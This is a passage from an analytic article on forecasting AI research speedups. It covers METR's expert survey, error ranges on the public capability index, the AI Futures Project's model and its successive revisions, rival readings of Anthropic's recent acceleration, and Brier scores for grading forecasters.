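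Eight people with experience in forecasting AI gave this a median chance of 20 percent, and ten superforecasters gave it 8 percent. METR then asked what chance they would give if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The first group's median rose to 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' to 18 percent, which removed most of the disagreement. Learning that AI had beaten people on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would have changed the forecasts little, because many forecasters already expected that by 2027.

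METR acknowledges weaknesses in the question. An imaginary panel of experts has to judge when two very different models perform equally well, and some participants seem to have understood the terms differently. With 18 participants, one or two unusual answers can also move a median.

METR's informal summary and formal question also use different baselines. The summary describes progress three times as fast as in the three years up to GPT-5, while the formal question compares it with 2018 to 2024. If progress had already sped up in 2024, the summary's threshold is harder to meet. The deadline is strict, because two full years must fit before 2029. If progress kept its 2018–2024 pace until mid-2027, it would then have to run at about 3.7 times that pace, rather than three times, to qualify.

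### A question about the public index

Forecasters can ask a simpler question using the public ECI. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 and that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it soon afterwards. The table shows how the record would rise from there on four paths. On the last path, progress starts at 20 points a year, and that rate rises smoothly by 50 percent each year.

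| Path | May 2027 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 181.5 | 189 | 204 |
| 20 points a year | 184 | 194 | 214 |
| 30 points a year | 189 | 204 | 234 |
| 20 points a year at first, then rising | 185 | 199 | 236 |

We can tell these paths apart only if the gap between them is large enough compared with the errors in the scores. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for GPT-4 extends about 4.5 points on either side of its score. A gain is the difference between two scores, so if new record holders have similar ranges and the errors are independent, the range for a gain is 4.5 × √2, or about 6.4 points either way. A result exactly on one path therefore rules out the other only if the paths are at least about 6.4 points apart. For the ranges around the two paths not to overlap, the paths have to be about 13 points apart.

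| Paths | 6.4 points apart after | 13 points apart after |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 20 points a year | 15 months | 31 months |
| 20 and 30 points a year | 8 months | 15 months |
| 20 points a year and the rising rate | 14 months | 19 months |
| 30 points a year and the rising rate | 27 months | 31 months |

A steady gain of 30 points a year and a rising rate of gain would therefore look alike until early 2029. Comparing one year's gain with the next helps only a little. On the rising path, the record gains 25 points in the first year and 37 in the second, a difference of 12. But this comparison uses three scores and counts the middle one twice, so its error range is 4.5 × √6, or about 11 points either way.

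Real errors could be smaller, because scores from the same version of the index share some of their errors, and averaging several models reduces error. But the timing of releases makes errors larger. Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by five points in a day, which equals the difference after a year between growth of 15 and 20 points a year.

Measuring gains from a score above the trend can also make steady progress look like a slowdown. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models. If progress returned to that trend of 14 points a year, the record would reach only 182 in November 2027, a gain of eight points.

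A usable question might be: "Will the highest ECI score of any publicly released model on November 30, 2027 be at least 28 points above the highest on November 30, 2026, with both scores taken from the version of the ECI online on the later date?" The threshold is twice the old trend. A yes would be strong evidence of a speedup but would not show whether the pace was still rising. On the rising path in the table, the answer would be no. Testing for a feedback loop also requires asking whether the following year's gain is larger still.

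A common way to score the answers is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 20 percent probability to an event that happened scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and someone who gave 50 percent scores 0.25. One question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so forecasters should answer many.

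### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published some of the most detailed forecasts and revised them often. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation of a leading AI company in three stages:

1. AI takes over coding, until an "automated coder" can replace the company's whole coding staff.
2. AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose directions, pick experiments and learn from the results. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary.
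3. AI improves itself without human researchers, until it approaches the limits of intelligence or progress fizzles out for lack of chips.

For the first stage, the original model extended METR's time-horizon trend to the task length at which the authors thought AI could replace coders. It slowed the trend to account for slower growth in chips and staff, and sped it up to account for AI's help with research and the possibility that later doublings get easier. In the last stage, progress can keep speeding up on the same chips only if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, which resembles the condition that r exceeds 1. The program runs many times with different values, some based on data and others on the authors' intuition, and produces a range of dates.

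Nobody knows which time horizon would be long enough to replace a coding staff. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to date the automated coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift in coding. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((final uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

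Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. Reaching the final uplift would take 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggested after a correction for Mythos Preview, it would arrive in late 2027. If current uplift was 1.2 and the other estimates stayed the same, it would arrive in spring 2029.

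All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for every method, and Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, had seen results from the simple uplift method before choosing values for it.

### Nineteen months of revisions

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, according to AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. These were not the authors' median dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the other authors expected the intelligence explosion later.

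The December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. Kokotajlo's median became late 2029 and Lifland's 2032. Most of this change came from a different treatment of how AI speeds up research, and less from new evidence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence.

In February 2026 the group compared actual progress with the scenario and found it was about two-thirds as fast as predicted, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). That average combined very different results. AI's uplift to research was only 17 percent of the predicted level, while company revenue was at 80 percent, according to a passage quoted on Second Thoughts. Revenue later exceeded the prediction.

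AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo's forecast of an automated coder and mid-2030 for Lifland's. Both had shortened their estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 percent time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This second change is a judgment about how hard the goal is, which METR's time-horizon measurements can't determine.

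By August the group estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, and it had moved its forecasts only slightly earlier. The *AI 2027* scenario was wrong about politics, since it had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects in mid-2026, and this had apparently not happened.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled changed the forecasts far more. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had contributed a 1.7-fold speedup, about five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had used a version of the model that put the chance of a speedup this large by November below 4 percent. All six authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown in development.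 They gave chances of 35 to 65 percent that AI would match top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

They dated the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Keep only simulations that match a speedup of 1.7 times | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
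| Extend the growth in AI's share of Anthropic's research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods use data from Anthropic, so one error could affect several of them. The earliest date is also sensitive to assumptions. The simulated dates moved later when the simulations also had to show a speedup of 1.2 times in May 2026, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those simulations than in most of the others.

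Zvi thought the update went in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputed the cause of the speedup. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in the chips used for experiments. A company has good reason to buy more of these chips when its researchers become more productive. Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to calculate that if the supply of these chips had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

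Tadepalli also doubted that uplift was large. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer to lose 98 percent of its researchers rather than its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli converted this to a speedup of about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, so the answer leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave. Uplift at OpenAI is probably higher than 1.3, but the survey is still good reason to distrust the figures of 7 and 12 for Anthropic.

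### If it was a one-time jump

The newsletter Scheme objects that a one-time jump would fit the same data. On this reading, Anthropic gained perhaps an extra year of progress and will now return to its old pace. The AI Futures Project's dates would then be too early, because they extend a temporary rate. METR's newest data from unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump, but they cover only a few months.

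In the spring, *Over eight months of progress in two* treated Mythos Preview's jump as the new rate of progress and projected a superhuman AI researcher around February 2027. But the next model, Opus 4.7, was close to the old trend.

The readings make different predictions for 2027. Suppose that Anthropic made one unit of progress per year until October 2025 and two units in the following year. If that was a one-time jump, the next year brings one unit, and the average since October 2025 falls to 1.5 times the old pace. In the table, the figures for the public record start from 174, and the last row uses an invented growth rate of 50 percent a year for both measures.

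| Reading | Anthropic's average pace since October 2025, in October 2027 | Public ECI record, November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | 1.5 times | About 188 |
| Steeper but steady trend | 2 times | About 194 |
| Growing feedback loop | 2.5 times | About 199 |

Anthropic's figures are more useful than the public record for telling the readings apart, but outsiders will see them only if the company or METR publishes another assessment. The arrival of a superhuman AI researcher would not distinguish between the last two rows, because Lifland and colleagues found that their research-taste trend reaches that level by the end of 2027 even if AI does not speed up progress any further.

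These numbers can't show whether the gains are mainly in checkable tasks, because both indices consist mostly of such tasks. Testing that requires a separate forecast, for example of the grades that expert reviewers give to AI-written research papers. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a test of research taste by P-Zero Research with eight tasks from AI development and results from 24 human experts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost, and scores for taste had doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. The test covers designing experiments and reading results but not choosing the problem, the part of research where AI should be weakest if its gains are mainly in checkable tasks.

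### Who has been right so far

Zvi reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is far higher, although 1.3 is at the edge of the range METR considered plausible. On the public ECI, the speedup was between 1.2 and 1.6 times. Greenblatt's forecast was therefore probably too low for Anthropic but not far off for the industry as a whole.

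Some forecasts of coding ability have been too high and others too low. *AI 2027*'s forecast for the end of 2025 was much too high. Cotra's January 2026 forecasts for the year looked much too low about a month later, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also raises an earlier estimate, from time horizons on easily checked software tasks about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks to about 20 times as long. The post therefore predicts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025, reversing an earlier expectation of slower progress.

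In the spring, Todd used Anthropic's index to forecast that Mythos Preview would have a 50 percent time horizon of around 40 hours and an 80 percent horizon of around 6 hours. Both estimates were higher than METR's figures of about 17 and 4 hours, though METR tested an early version of the model and METR's tasks were too short to measure a 40-hour horizon. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on real work.

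The August version of the AI Futures Model appears to have missed by the most. It gave a 4 percent chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November. If that happened, the forecast's Brier score is 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. But the 1.7 figure comes partly from METR's guess about AI's share of the speedup. If the total speedup was only 1.3 times, AI's part cannot have been 1.7, and the model's low probability was justified.

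Splitting a forecast into parts makes errors easier to find. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a review of Cotra's 2020 forecast, which had a median of 2050 for transformative AI. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing power, but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the real rate was about 200 percent. Someone who scored only the final date would have to wait decades to discover this error.

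The best-known recent forecasts cannot be scored yet. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, he switched to expecting AI that matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, moved his most likely year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028 a probability of more than 50 percent, while Ege Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, gives it 20 percent. If it happens by then, Erdil's Brier score will be 0.64 and Kokotajlo's will be less than 0.25. If it doesn't, Erdil's will be 0.04 and Kokotajlo's will be more than 0.25.
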